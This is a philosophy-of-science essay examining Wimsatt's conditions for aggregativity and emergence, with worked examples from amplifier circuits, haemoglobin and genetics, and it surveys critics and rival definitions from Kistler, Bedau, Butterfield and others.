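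The interaction condition looks more doubtful, because the gains multiply. Adding an amplifier with a gain of 2 would raise the total gain by 30 if the chain's gain was 30, and by 120 if it was 120, so its contribution seems to depend on the other amplifiers. Wimsatt nevertheless counts a product as aggregative, because he takes the exponent to be the interesting quantity here, as the decibel scale for sound reflects. In decibels, the four gains are 6.02, 9.54, 13.98 and 12.04, which add up to the total of 41.58. Each amplifier then adds a fixed amount, and perceived loudness also grows roughly in step with the decibels.

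The example has a simpler defence than taking logarithms, which may look like a trick because it turns any product of positive numbers into a sum. The amplifier with a gain of 5 multiplies its input by 5 wherever it stands in the chain and whatever stands next to it. No amplifier changes what another one does, as the interaction condition requires. Wimsatt also allows several ways of combining parts, depending on the property and the question someone is asking. One is the logical "or", as in a building where the alarm sounds if at least one smoke detector goes off.

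So far all the amplifiers have been in series, and the picture changes if someone wires them differently. Suppose the signal goes into two parallel branches, the first with gains of 2 and 3, the second with gains of 5 and 4, and the circuit adds the two outputs:

$$2\times 3 + 5\times 4 = 26$$

Now exchange the 3 and the 5:

$$2\times 5 + 3\times 4 = 22$$

The rearrangement condition fails, though not for every exchange. Swapping the 2 and the 3 inside their branch leaves the gain at 26, and so does swapping the two branches. Someone who could not see the wiring could learn a good deal about how the circuit is organized by finding which exchanges make no difference.

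In Wimsatt's own version each branch gets an equal share of the signal, which would turn 26 and 22 into 13 and 11. His 1997 paper compares several circuits on this assumption. With gains of 1, 2, 4 and 8, his formulas give these results:

| Arrangement | Total gain |
|---|---|
| All four in series | 1 × 2 × 4 × 8 = 64 |
| 1, 2 and 4 side by side, then 8 | (1 + 2 + 4)/3 × 8 ≈ 18.7 |
| 1 and 2 side by side, then 4 and 8 side by side | (1 + 2)/2 × (4 + 8)/2 = 9 |
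| One branch with 1 then 4, another with 2 then 8 | (1 × 4)/2 + (2 × 8)/2 = 10 |

(For the last circuit Wimsatt prints 7.5, apparently because he added the gains within each branch when his formula multiplies them. His point survives the correction.)

Wimsatt concludes that total gain is not an aggregative property. It looked like one only because people connect amplifiers in series and overlook that this is already a form of organization. The amplifiers also have parts, which nobody can rearrange at will, and half a resistor does not work like a whole one.

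### From mass to haemoglobin

In the 2006 paper Wimsatt applies the four conditions to a range of properties. The entries for some of them are as follows, where "yes" means that the property meets the condition:

| Property | Rearrangement | Size | Regrouping | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Volume | restricted | yes | yes | no |
| Critical mass of nuclear fuel | yes, restricted | no | yes | no |
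| Stability of a rock pile | only for identical rocks | no | no | no |
| Gain of ideal amplifiers in series | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Wimsatt regards mass as the only truly aggregative property in his table. He puts energy, momentum and electric charge in the same class, and suggests that these quantities have conservation laws because they are aggregative however a system is divided. In the earlier paper he remarks that someone who takes a steer to the butcher and gets back several hundred pounds less meat blames the butcher rather than a loss of emergent interactions.

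Even this short list needs qualifying. A helium nucleus has about three quarters of one per cent less mass than two separate protons and two separate neutrons, because energy left the system when they joined. Wimsatt restricts his claim about mass and energy to ordinary conditions, in which the effect on mass is too small to notice. Energy is a harder case for him because it can depend on how the parts are arranged. Two opposite electric charges, for example, have less energy when they are close together than when they are far apart. Total energy is conserved, because something else gains what the charges lose, but a conserved quantity need not be the sum of what the parts have on their own.

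Volume is not additive when the parts fit into one another's gaps. A bucket of sand and a bucket of marbles fill two buckets if the sand lies on top of the marbles, but less if mixed together. Wimsatt's example is salt dissolved in water. Both papers state that the solution takes up less room than the water alone, which appears to be false for table salt. At room temperature, 90 grams of water fill about 90.2 millilitres and 10 grams of salt crystals about 4.6, a total of 94.8 millilitres. The solution has a density of about 1.07 grams per millilitre, so its 100 grams fill about 93.4 millilitres. That is more than the water alone but less than the water and salt separately, so Wimsatt's conclusion about volume still holds for table salt. A small amount of some other salts, such as dry magnesium sulphate, does make the water shrink.

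The critical mass is the amount of uranium or plutonium needed to keep a nuclear chain reaction going. When a nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other nuclei or escape through the surface. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. For a bare sphere of uranium-235, the critical mass is roughly 50 kilograms. Two 30-kilogram lumps are harmless when they are far apart, but a single 60-kilogram sphere would start a runaway reaction. This violates the size condition, because adding material changes what the system does and not just how much of it there is. The property meets Wimsatt's conditions on rearrangement and regrouping only if the shape and density stay the same. In a thin sheet, the same 60 kilograms would lose too many neutrons to sustain the reaction.

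Of the four conditions, the one about size is closest to Wei and colleagues' claim about language models, since they also compared small systems with large ones. The comparison is inexact because a physicist can add uranium to a lump, but developers train a larger language model from scratch rather than adding parts to a smaller one.

A pile of rocks is close to most people's idea of a mere aggregate, and its mass is aggregative, but its stability fails almost all of Wimsatt's conditions for aggregativity. Exchanging two rocks of different shapes may bring the pile down, and so may removing one. Wimsatt adds that the pile must stay in a constant field of force, so its stability also depends on something outside it. Because the same pile has an aggregative mass and an emergent stability, the example shows why he applies his conditions to properties, while Levins classified whole systems.

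Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is his example of parts that help one another. It has four subunits, and each can bind one oxygen molecule. When one subunit binds oxygen, the others change shape slightly and bind it more easily. Biochemists describe the result with the formula

$$Y = \frac{p^{\,n}}{p_{50}^{\,n} + p^{\,n}}$$

where $Y$ is the share of binding sites that hold oxygen, $p$ is the pressure of oxygen, and $p_{50}$ is the pressure at which half the sites are full. The exponent $n$ is 1 if the subunits act independently. For human haemoglobin it is about 2.7, and $p_{50}$ is about 26 millimetres of mercury.

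In the lungs, where the pressure is about 100, haemoglobin fills about 97% of its sites. In hard-working muscle, at a pressure of 20, only 33% stay filled, so it delivers 64% of what it could carry. Independent subunits with the same $p_{50}$ would go from 79% full to 43% and deliver 36%. The best possible $p_{50}$ for these two pressures would raise that only to 38%. For comparison, Wimsatt points to the lamprey, a jawless fish whose haemoglobin can work as a single unit.

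The extra delivery is emergent in Wimsatt's sense because it depends on how the four subunits affect one another. It also has a reductive explanation, in the subunits' shapes and how they fit together, so it meets his original demand.

### The choice of parts

Wimsatt's conditions apply to a system only once it is divided into parts, and a property may meet them under one division but not another. A property is truly aggregative only if it meets all four conditions under every possible decomposition. Very few properties do, so critics complain that his definition makes nearly everything emergent. He finds it more useful to compare decompositions and see which comes closest to meeting the conditions.

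His main example is from genetics. Suppose a chromosome carries gene A or its variant a in one place, and gene B or its variant b in another. In one population, half the chromosomes carry A with B, and half carry a with b. In a second population, half carry A with b, and half carry a with B. The two populations contain the same genes in the same proportions. If gene frequencies alone determined which combinations the eggs and sperm carry, a quarter of them would carry both A and B in each population.

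But genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange segments, which separates some neighbouring genes. If this separates A from B in one tenth of cases, then after one round of random mating, 47.5% of the eggs and sperm in the first population carry both, compared with 2.5% in the second. Chromosomes carrying both started at 50% and 0%, so the frequencies of whole chromosomes are a much better guide to these results than the frequencies of single genes.

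Wimsatt's table therefore has two entries for the frequency of the different kinds of egg and sperm. This frequency fails the rearrangement condition if the parts are genes and meets it if they are chromosomes. He lists it as failing the size and regrouping conditions in both cases. Chromosomes are not fully independent either. Each animal inherits two sets, one from each parent, and under random mating a statistical link between two different chromosomes only halves each generation.

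Both decompositions are valid, because biologists need genes for some problems and chromosomes for others. So "emergent", in Wimsatt's sense, is short for "emergent relative to these parts", and two people can disagree about whether a property is emergent because they have divided the system differently.

The choice of parts can also depend on the tools of a science. In *Aggregativity*, Wimsatt repeats the mathematician Jack Cowan's joke that a biophysicist is interested in the properties of an organism that stay the same after someone puts it in a blender. Laboratories do blend tissue to extract large molecules, and any property that depended on how the cells were arranged is lost before the measurements start.

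### How idealized models hide organization

Scientists prefer decompositions that come close to meeting the four conditions, and Wimsatt thinks they have good reason to, because such decompositions make theories simpler. He borrows an example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. To predict how natural selection will change a population, a biologist may have to track the frequency of every combination of genes. For ten genes with two variants each, that means 524,799 independent frequencies. If eggs and sperm unite at random, 1,023 are enough. If the genes are also statistically independent, 10 are enough, and if they also affect fitness without interacting, the biologist can treat each gene separately, using a single frequency.

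Each of these assumptions removes some of the organization from the model. Wimsatt warns that people can forget they made them. They then treat the independence of the genes as a finding, when it was an assumption of the model, and conclude that organisms are nothing but bags of genes. He finds the same mistake in the claim that the mind is nothing but neural activity.

The amplifier example also contains an assumption of this kind, that gain is constant. A real amplifier has a constant gain only for signals within a certain range of strengths. Suppose one amplifier has a gain of 10 and a maximum output of 1 volt, and another has a gain of 3 and a maximum output of 30 volts. A 0.2-volt signal comes out at 3 volts if the amplifier with a gain of 10 is first, and at 1 volt if it is second. So the order matters even in series. Wimsatt recalls that owners of older hi-fi systems had to connect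 the pre-amplifier before the main amplifier. In the wrong order, the main amplifier could not detect the faint signal from the record player, and its own amplified noise could destroy the pre-amplifier.

An engineer can still treat a chain of real amplifiers as aggregative if the signals stay small and errors of a few per cent do not matter. Wimsatt does not object to this if the engineer states the range and the tolerance. A property can therefore meet a condition approximately, and count as aggregative for one purpose but not another.

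Sometimes the equations themselves give the wrong impression. Levins proposed two formulas for the fitness of an organism that lives in a mixture of environments. If the organism spends a share $p_i$ of its time in environment $i$, where its fitness is $W_i$, they are

$$W_{\text{fine}} = \sum_i p_i W_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_{\text{coarse}} = \prod_i W_i^{\,p_i}$$

The first formula is for environments that alternate so quickly that the organism experiences only their average. The second is for long spells, each of which the organism has to survive. If it spends half its time where its fitness is 0.9 and half where it is 0.1, the first formula gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.3.

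Wimsatt concludes that fitness is not an aggregative function of the fitnesses in the separate environments, although both formulas seem to describe an aggregative property because neither includes the order of the environments. Changing only the order can turn the quick alternation into two long spells, and the formulas give different fitnesses for these two patterns. If fitness were aggregative, it would stay the same. Each formula is an approximation for one pattern of environments, so the order affects which formula applies.

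He illustrates the two patterns with a fruit fly and a water buffalo on a giant chessboard, where the air is 0°C above some squares and 50°C above the others. Both animals do best at about 25°C. If the squares are 10 metres wide, the buffalo crosses them before its body can heat up or cool down, and is as comfortable as it would be at the average temperature, but the fly is in serious danger. The right formula therefore depends on the animal's size as well as the environment, which nobody could tell from the algebra.

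Aggregative behaviour can even be a product of elaborate organization. The machinery that distributes chromosomes to eggs and sperm, which Wimsatt regards as a complicated adaptation, makes the chromosomes behave almost like independent units. He compares it to a computer that adds numbers correctly. The total does not depend on the order of the numbers, but the computer is not a mere aggregate of its components.

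Wimsatt expects claims of emergence to become more common as scientists explain more. Reductionists such as Nagel expected them to disappear, because they took such claims for temporary admissions of ignorance. Wimsatt's reason is that research on a complex system usually begins with a simple model in which the parts are alike and hardly interact, and later models add differences and interactions. He thinks the Human Genome Project followed this course, with bold early claims about what a list of genes would explain and more qualified ones later. His definition also changes how explained properties are classified. Quantum mechanics explains how the properties of silver chloride depend on the arrangement of its silver and chlorine. That explanation rules them out as a case of emergence under Broad's definition, but they are emergent under Wimsatt's because they depend on that arrangement.

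## Objections to Wimsatt's definition and the replies

### Almost everything comes out emergent

Under Wimsatt's definition, nearly every property of nearly every system is emergent. He counts eight of the ten examples in his table as apparent cases of emergence. Only mass is fully aggregative, and therefore not emergent at all. He calls full aggregativity an "almost impossibly strong" demand.

In *Sixteen Years Later*, the philosopher Olivier Sartenaer explains why such a broad concept is a problem, although he is not writing about Wimsatt. The more things a concept covers, the less people learn about something from hearing that the concept applies to it. If everything emerges, from quantum systems to ecosystems, the concept is empty. Sartenaer notes that some emergentists have gladly accepted that everything is emergent, except perhaps the elementary parts of reality and some idealized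 aggregates of them. Wimsatt's position is close to theirs.

Sartenaer describes two definitions of emergence that are too liberal. The first calls a property emergent if the whole has it and none of the parts does. A wall made of a thousand one-kilogram bricks weighs a ton, and no brick does, so the wall's weight would be emergent. Wimsatt's definition avoids this mistake because the weight meets all four of his conditions for aggregativity. The second calls a property emergent if nobody can reduce it to the parts in isolation. Even the most radical reductionist accepts that such properties exist. Wimsatt's definition is more exposed to this criticism, since the parts in isolation do not explain a property that depends on their organization.

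Wimsatt replies that the pattern of failed conditions is much more interesting than the label "emergent". Four conditions can fail in fifteen combinations, though links between them may rule some out. The differences matter in practice, since someone who knows that critical mass fails the size condition will store nuclear fuel in small lumps.

A word that applies to almost everything can also be useful if people often start by assuming that it doesn't. Nearly all moving machinery has friction, and engineers need the word because their simplest models leave friction out. But they also say how much friction there is and where. The objection is right that a scientist who says only that a property is emergent in Wimsatt's sense has told us very little.

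In *The Material Mind*, Max Kistler tries to define emergence more narrowly. He agrees with Wimsatt that scientists can explain emergent properties, but wants to explain more clearly what is new about them. He begins by testing Wimsatt's conditions on a quartz crystal, which is transparent although its microscopic components are not. Exchanging some of its molecules, or removing a few, leaves it transparent. Kistler concludes that an emergent property can meet the conditions on rearrangement, size and regrouping.

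This objection does little to weaken Wimsatt's definition. A property needs to fail only one of his conditions to count as emergent, and Kistler accepts that all emergent properties depend on interactions among the parts. The crystal also passes the other tests only if the changes to it are small. Crushing it and pressing the grains together produces a white lump, because light scatters where the grains meet.

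Kistler also argues that interaction isn't enough for emergence, since the stones in a heap attract one another by gravity, yet the heap's mass is just the sum of their masses. But Wimsatt's condition concerns only interactions that affect the property in question, and the attraction between the stones has no measurable effect on the heap's mass.

By Kistler's own criterion, a property is emergent if and only if the law that connects the parts with the whole is non-linear. The law for forces on a body is linear, because the forces simply add up. The stability of a molecule is emergent, because the expression for its energy contains terms that depend on the distance between two particles, so the total is not the sum of what each would have alone. Unfortunately, the criterion also makes mass emergent, which was the only property in Wimsatt's table that had not counted as emergent. Like a helium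 nucleus, a solid has slightly less mass than its separate parts, and Kistler accepts that its mass is therefore emergent.

The definition also includes cases where nothing new seems to have appeared. According to an old law of psychology, the strength $S$ of a sensation depends on the intensity $I$ of the stimulus as $S = k\log I$, where $k$ is a constant. The law is non-linear, but doubling the intensity of a light only adds $k\log 2$ to the sensation. Kistler therefore adds a condition from topology, the study of which shapes can be deformed into one another without cutting or merging anything. His example is colour. Pure wavelengths of visible light lie on a line from about 400 to 700 nanometres, but the colours that people see form roughly a circle, on which violet and red are neighbours despite being at opposite ends of the line.

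The comparison is uneven, however, because pure wavelengths produce only part of the circle. The purples that close it need mixtures of light, which do not lie on the line. If we compare pure wavelengths only with the colours they produce, a piece of a line corresponds to a piece of a circle, and we can bend one into the other.

Sartenaer narrows the concept differently, and distinguishes three kinds of emergence:

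- Theoretical emergence: nobody can derive theories about the whole from theories about the parts.
- Explanatory emergence: full knowledge of how the parts behave does not adequately explain how the whole behaves.
- Causal emergence: the whole has causal powers that no combination of the parts' powers provides.

He suggests that explanatory emergence occurs when belonging to a certain whole determines which of their dispositions the parts manifest. He finds it plausible that this happens in a limited class of cases, which would keep the concept from being trivial, but he leaves open which cases. His definitions are much narrower than Wimsatt's and much harder to apply to a circuit or a protein.

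### A different question about the mind

Suppose someone asks whether the mind is irreducible to the brain, and a follower of Wimsatt answers that the mind is emergent. Under Wimsatt's definition, this means that mental properties depend on how the parts of the brain are organized. Functionalists believe this, and so did Broad, although they disagree about whether anyone could explain pain in terms of the brain. A listener who doesn't know the definition will probably take the answer as a "yes".

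Wimsatt refuses to "cede ownership of the term" to philosophers in the case of "reduction", and argues that some supposed opponents of reduction reject only the standard philosophical account of it. He could say the same about "emergence". But the confusion would remain, because scientists and philosophers read each other and would still use the word in different senses.

A definition can analyse a concept that people already have, in which case it should fit the cases they apply the concept to, or it can replace the concept with another that serves some purpose better. Physicists replaced "warm" with temperature, which they can measure and put into equations. Temperature is still a good concept even though a metal railing feels colder on a cold morning than a wooden one at the same temperature, but you can't use a thermometer to find out which railing would be more pleasant to hold.

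Wimsatt's definition is a good analysis of how many scientists use "emergent", but it can't be an analysis of Broad's concept. People who have been using Broad's concept would be replacing it with a different one, so they should ask what they can do with the new concept.

One advantage of Wimsatt's definition is that it does not prejudge whether neuroscientists will succeed in reducing mental properties, as Kistler wants. People can agree that pain is emergent because it depends on the organization of the brain, and then investigate whether this organization explains it. With Broad's definition, they have to settle whether it does before they can call pain emergent.

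Kistler thinks that the qualities of experience are no more mysterious in principle than those of chemical compounds, and that they seem more mysterious only because scientists are further from finding the laws that produce them. Chalmers would disagree. No definition settles this dispute, so Kistler has to argue for his side separately.

Sartenaer restricts the word "emergence" to things that are continuous with their basis in one respect and discontinuous with it in another, so that emergentism stays between radical reductionism and dualism. A property with a complete reductive explanation would seem to fail this requirement. He allows that concepts which fail it may be useful, but thinks that calling them "emergence" confuses the debate.

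The critics are right that Wimsatt's definition does not settle whether the mind is irreducible. That is a reason not to cite it as if it did, and perhaps to qualify the word "emergence" each time it is used. But the objection does not show that the definition is wrong for traffic jams and circuits, where irreducibility was not in question.

### Verdicts that change with the parts

Wimsatt holds that the frequencies of different kinds of egg and sperm depend on organization in one way if the parts are genes and in another if they are chromosomes. An opponent can extend this by treating a whole animal as a single part. There is then nothing to rearrange or regroup, so none of the animal's properties is emergent. It seems people can get whichever verdict they like by choosing the parts.

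Kistler insists that people can be wrong about whether a property is emergent, and that the answer must not depend on which theories scientists accept. He rejects Broad's criterion partly because he reads it as making the properties of silver chloride emergent only relative to the chemistry of 1925.

The verdict on gene effects in Wimsatt's table changed because biologists had been mistaken about genes, so this case does not have the same fault, although it may seem to. According to the classical model of inheritance, a gene has the same effect wherever it lies on a chromosome, and Wimsatt lists gene effects under that model as meeting every condition except the one on size. In the molecular model, a gene's position can change its effect, so the conditions on rearrangement and regrouping fail as well. Gene effects had depended on position all along, and biologists corrected their mistake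 as scientists correct other factual claims.

Choosing different parts is not the same as changing the theory. Whether a property is emergent depends on the parts chosen, just as speed depends on a reference point. A train passenger can be still relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both statements are true whatever she thinks, and each is complete only if it mentions the seat or the track. Biologists can likewise check whether a property is emergent relative to genes and whether it is emergent relative to chromosomes.

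Comparing the two can also teach biologists something. If two gene variants occur together more often than chance would predict, random mating gradually removes the excess. If $D_0$ is the excess at the start, the excess after $t$ generations is

$$D_t = (1-r)^t D_0$$

where $r$ is the share of eggs and sperm in which the two genes are no longer in the combination that the animal inherited. For close neighbours with an $r$ of 0.1, about 35% of the excess is left after ten generations. For genes on different chromosomes, $r$ is 0.5, and only about 0.1% is left.

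$r$ is also 0.5 for genes that are very far apart on the same chromosome. Wimsatt concludes that the chromosome can't be the whole reason the excess takes several generations to disappear. Part of the reason is that each animal inherits two sets of genes. Nobody would notice this by looking only at genes or only at chromosomes.

Wimsatt lets the purpose of an investigation and the relevant theories influence which way of combining the parts counts as mere aggregation, so some freedom remains. He prefers to divide a system into parts that are also "robust", which roughly means that several independent methods detect them. Chromosomes are a good example, because biologists can see them under a microscope and also infer them from the results of breeding.

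Wimsatt's notion of emergence is not subjective as long as the speaker specifies the parts, the rule for combining them and the acceptable error. People rarely specify all three when they call something emergent.

### Novelty over time

In *Emergent Evolution* (1923), C. Lloyd Morgan, like other like-minded thinkers, wanted to understand how life and mind could appear in a world that once had neither. Wimsatt's composition function does not explain this, because it relates a property a system has now to the parts it has now. Biologists could know exactly how a living cell depends on its molecules without knowing how the first cell came about.

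Kistler defends leaving history out of the definition because he considers emergence a relation between a whole and its parts at a single time. He thinks some philosophers confuse it with causation. One of them, E. J. Lowe, compared consciousness to a spider's web, which the spider produces and which then exists independently of it. Kistler finds the comparison misleading because a web remains after the spider has finished it, and can outlast the spider, but a mental state ends as soon as the underlying brain activity does.

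Even for the simplest molecule, which consists of two hydrogen nuclei and one electron, how it formed and why it is stable are separate questions. The first is about the history of how the nuclei came together. The molecule is stable because its energy is lowest when the nuclei are about 0.106 nanometres apart, and this explanation is the same whatever that history was.

This is a good reason to keep the questions separate, but it does not make the historical one less interesting. The philosopher Paul Humphreys has also given reasons for thinking that time matters to emergence itself. In *How Properties Emerge* (1997) he described a process he called fusion, in which properties of separate things combine into one property of the whole and no longer exist separately. His main candidates were entangled states in quantum mechanics, such as this state of two electrons:

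$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(|\uparrow\downarrow\rangle - |\downarrow\uparrow\rangle\big)$$

The arrows stand for the electrons' spins. If physicists measure both spins along the same direction, they always get opposite results, but neither electron has a definite spin state of its own. Kistler also regards entangled states as paradigm cases of emergence. They are awkward for Wimsatt because his four conditions presuppose an equation that takes the properties of the individual parts as inputs. The electrons' individual properties don't determine the state of the pair, so his conditions cannot be applied.

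Fusion would also offer a way around Kim's argument that irreducible properties have no effects. If the original properties no longer exist when the fused property acts, they can't compete with it as causes. But accepting fusion means giving up supervenience in Kim's sense, which requires the base properties to be present at the same time as the property that depends on them.

Humphreys returned to the subject in *Synchronic and Diachronic Emergence* (2008), arguing that when a notion of emergence depends on how a state came about, two states can be indistinguishable even though only one is emergent. For example, thousands of starlings may form a pattern in the air because each reacts to its neighbours, and an artist could hang model birds in exactly the same positions. Both patterns depend on how the birds are arranged, so both are emergent in Wimsatt's sense. A definition that counts only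 the live flock's pattern as emergent has to mention its history. Humphreys concluded that nobody had yet found an account that covers both emergence at a time and emergence over time.

Wimsatt's framework takes some account of history. Levins's evolved systems have a past that makes their parts hard to identify, and an observer could apply the four conditions repeatedly as a system changes. With Huygens's pendulum clocks, the observer could find out when they had settled into a common rhythm, but not why. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who claims that Wimsatt's definition covers everything people have meant by emergence.

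### A word that explains nothing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, complained more bluntly in his widely read 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence* that people call intelligence an emergent phenomenon as if that explained it. Accepting the statement, he writes, doesn't help anyone make new predictions about how minds behave. He suggests deleting the word "emergent" from such sentences to see whether they lose anything. The usual definition fits everything larger than a quark, he argues, so calling a market crash emergent gives almost no information about it.

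Yudkowsky accepts the phrase "emerges from" if a specific model follows. For example, one can say that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, because quantum electrodynamics describes those interactions in detail and other people can test it.

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a short response on LessWrong, objects that "consciousness is an emergent phenomenon" conveys something that "consciousness is a phenomenon" does not. That is true, because the first sentence rules out a soul independent of the brain. But it doesn't help someone who already believes that brains produce consciousness and wants to know how.

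A commenter under another reply, *Is Emergence Magic?*, complains that Yudkowsky attacked confused versions of emergence and ignored its leading philosophical defenders. The complaint has some merit. Broad's theory made a definite claim about chemistry that turned out to be false, so the theory had content.

The same commenter recalls an exchange in which a reader offered superconductivity and ferromagnetism as perfect examples of emergent phenomena. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were examples too. Wimsatt's conditions give a better answer for magnets, because they distinguish iron from a material that isn't ferromagnetic. The interaction condition approximately holds for a salt whose magnetic atoms are far apart, since each atom responds to a magnetic field almost as if it were alone, and twice as many atoms give twice the response. The condition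 fails for iron below about 770°C, where the atoms line one another up and a piece of iron can stay magnetic without any field.

Yudkowsky has a point about superconductivity. The ordinary resistance of a copper wire also depends on how its atoms are arranged, so it is as emergent in Wimsatt's sense as a superconductor's lack of resistance.

Naming the failed condition does add a prediction, though often a modest one. An engineer who hears that a circuit's gain fails the rearrangement condition can predict that exchanging some amplifiers will change the gain. To know which ones, and by how much, she needs the composition function, which is the kind of specific model Yudkowsky asks for. He and Wimsatt disagree less than their titles suggest, since neither thinks that calling a property emergent explains it.

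The conditions are most useful for finding mistakes in models. Wimsatt gives the example of group selection, in which natural selection favours some groups of animals over others. Biologists who began with genes and individual organisms found that group selection had no significant effect, but one of their simplifying assumptions amounted to saying that groups did not exist.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose one group contains 80 animals that help the others and 20 that don't, and a second group contains 20 helpers and 80 others. Each animal has on average one offspring, plus a bonus equal to the share of helpers in its group, and helping costs a helper 0.1 offspring. If offspring take after their parents, the next generation looks like this:

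| | Helpers | Others | Share of helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that began with 80 helpers | 136 | 36 | 79.1% |
| Group that began with 20 helpers | 22 | 96 | 18.6% |
| Both groups together | 158 | 132 | 54.5% |
| The same 200 animals in a single group | 140 | 150 | 48.3% |

The share of helpers falls within each group, but their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 54.5% because the group with more helpers grows faster. A model that puts all the animals in a single group wrongly predicts a fall to 48.3%. A biologist who only called the result emergent would have missed this mistake, but checking whether the result met the regrouping condition would have required comparing the last two rows.

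## Other definitions of emergence that allow reduction

Philosophers and physicists besides Wimsatt have proposed several definitions of emergence under which a property can be emergent and still have a reductive explanation. These definitions differ on ordinary examples, such as whether the temperature of a gas is emergent.

### Derivable only by simulation

The philosopher Mark Bedau developed his definition with computer models of complex systems in mind. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau 1997) considers a system whose parts change according to a fixed rule. The system's large-scale states consist entirely of the states of its parts. A large-scale state is weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the rule and the system's external conditions, "but only by simulation", which means applying the rule step by step and checking whether the state appears. The external conditions are the starting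 state, anything that enters or leaves the system, and the outcomes of any chance events.

His main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are. A pattern of five living cells called the R pentomino spreads irregularly, throws off smaller patterns and settles down after 1,103 steps. As far as anyone knew in 1997, the only way to find this out was to run the game.

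Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, compares this with a simpler game, Spreading Life, in which a dead cell comes alive if it has any living neighbour and no cell ever dies. A single living cell grows into a square with sides of $2t+1$ cells after $t$ steps, so we can calculate that there will be 4,004,001 living cells after 1,000 steps without working through each step. Bedau calls this a short-cut derivation, and a property that has one is not weakly emergent. The oscillator circuit is not weakly emergent either, because a formula gives its charge at any future time.

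Under this definition, whether a behaviour is weakly emergent depends on whether a short-cut exists, not on whether anyone has found one. If someone found a formula for the R pentomino, this would show that its behaviour had never been weakly emergent. Calculating speed doesn't matter either, because even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps.

*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the philosopher Jessica Wilson's objection that a definition based on what people can derive concerns their knowledge and not the world. Bedau can reply that whether a short-cut exists is a mathematical fact, whatever people know. But it is then hard to establish that anything is weakly emergent, since decades of failure to find a short-cut don't prove that there is none. Conway proved that patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation, so no single method can tell, for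 every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. A short-cut could still exist for any particular pattern.

The line between a simulation and a short-cut is not sharp either. In 1984 the programmer Bill Gosper published an algorithm for running the Game of Life that stores what happened to blocks of cells and reuses the results. If a pattern is regular enough, the algorithm can skip a huge number of steps. Bedau accepts that weak emergence comes in degrees.

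Thorén and Gerlee, in *Weak Emergence and Complexity*, worry instead that only chaotic systems might be weakly emergent, because people can use any large-scale regularities in a system as short-cuts. Bedau's own work contains a test case, a variant of the Game of Life called 3-3 Life, in which a living cell survives only if exactly three neighbours are alive. Every starting pattern soon shrinks to a few small ones that stay still or blink. Anyone who knows this can predict, without running the game, that a pattern will not grow for ever.

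Bedau does not count this as a short-cut, because people learned the regularity by watching simulations and did not derive it from the rule. His reply is consistent, but it means a weakly emergent property can be very easy to predict.

### Novel and robust behaviour

The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield thinks emergence has no single best definition, and he accepts Bedau's as one of several. In *Less is Different* (2011), he calls behaviour emergent if it is novel and robust relative to some comparison class, often the system's parts or smaller versions of the same system. His companion paper, *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, explains both terms. "Novel" means roughly that nobody can define the behaviour in terms of the comparison class, or that it has striking features the class lacks. "Robust" means that the behaviour stays the same when the choice of class, or the assumptions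 about it, change.

Butterfield uses "reduction" to mean deduction. A theory of the whole reduces to a theory of the parts if it follows logically from that theory and definitions linking the two theories' vocabularies. This is close to Nagel's account, which Kim criticized. It seems to rule out emergence, because a valid deduction only draws out what its premises already contain, and it is hard to see how that could be novel. He answers that people can deduce novel behaviour by letting some quantity, such as the number of parts, go to infinity.

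One of his examples is a magnet in which each atom points up or down. The average direction $m$ of a single atom is $\tanh h$, where $h$ is the strength of the outside magnetic field relative to the temperature. It rises smoothly from −1 to 1 as the field changes from strongly downward to strongly upward. In a real magnet, neighbouring atoms tend to line up. As a simplified extreme case, suppose that $N$ atoms always point the same way. Then

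$$m = \tanh(Nh)$$

With one atom, $h$ has to rise from −1 to 1 to take $m$ from −0.76 to 0.76, but with a thousand atoms it has to rise only from −0.001 to 0.001. The curve is smooth for any finite number of atoms, and $m$ jumps only when there are infinitely many.

The same is true of more realistic models. Physicists calculate the properties of a material from the sum

$$Z = \sum_s e^{-H(s)/kT}$$

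which has one term for each possible arrangement $s$ of the particles, where $H(s)$ is the energy of that arrangement, $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is a constant. Under assumptions that hold very widely, each term changes smoothly with the temperature, and so does any finite sum of them. But thermodynamics describes freezing and boiling as jumps. To deduce a jump, physicists have to treat the material as if it had infinitely many particles. They did not accept this easily, and in 1937 Hendrik Kramers put the matter to a vote at a meeting in memory of the physicist Van der Waals.

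Someone who insists on a finite number of particles can't deduce the jump, and may conclude that boiling is irreducible. Butterfield thinks this explains some of the controversy about reduction. *Appearing Out of Nowhere (2014)*, a work on quantum gravity, takes the main lesson of his papers to be that emergence and reduction have no necessary connection.

A kettle of water boils even though it contains a finite number of molecules. Butterfield argues that a weaker kind of novel behaviour, a rise so steep that it looks like a jump, appears before the number becomes infinite, and that only this weaker kind is physically real. He adopts the philosopher Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite system undergoes a phase transition if the corresponding infinite system would have a jump or a similar break. One can add that the finite system must be large enough, which is vague, but the word "boil"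 is vague too.

### Coarse-graining

Many physicists take their idea of emergence from Philip Anderson's 1972 article *More Is Different*. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same few basic laws, but denied that anyone could reconstruct the behaviour of large systems from those laws. He concluded that each science needs its own concepts and laws. He did not define emergence exactly, but definitions by coarse-graining explain how a higher-level science can have its own laws even when the parts determine everything that happens.

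Coarse-graining means replacing many detailed variables by a few that still predict the system's behaviour. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, start with a detailed theory, in which a state $a$ changes according to a rule $E_{\text{micro}}$, and a coarse theory with its own states and its own rule $E_{\text{macro}}$. A map $\Phi$ gives the coarse state that corresponds to each detailed one. The coarse theory emerges from the detailed one if

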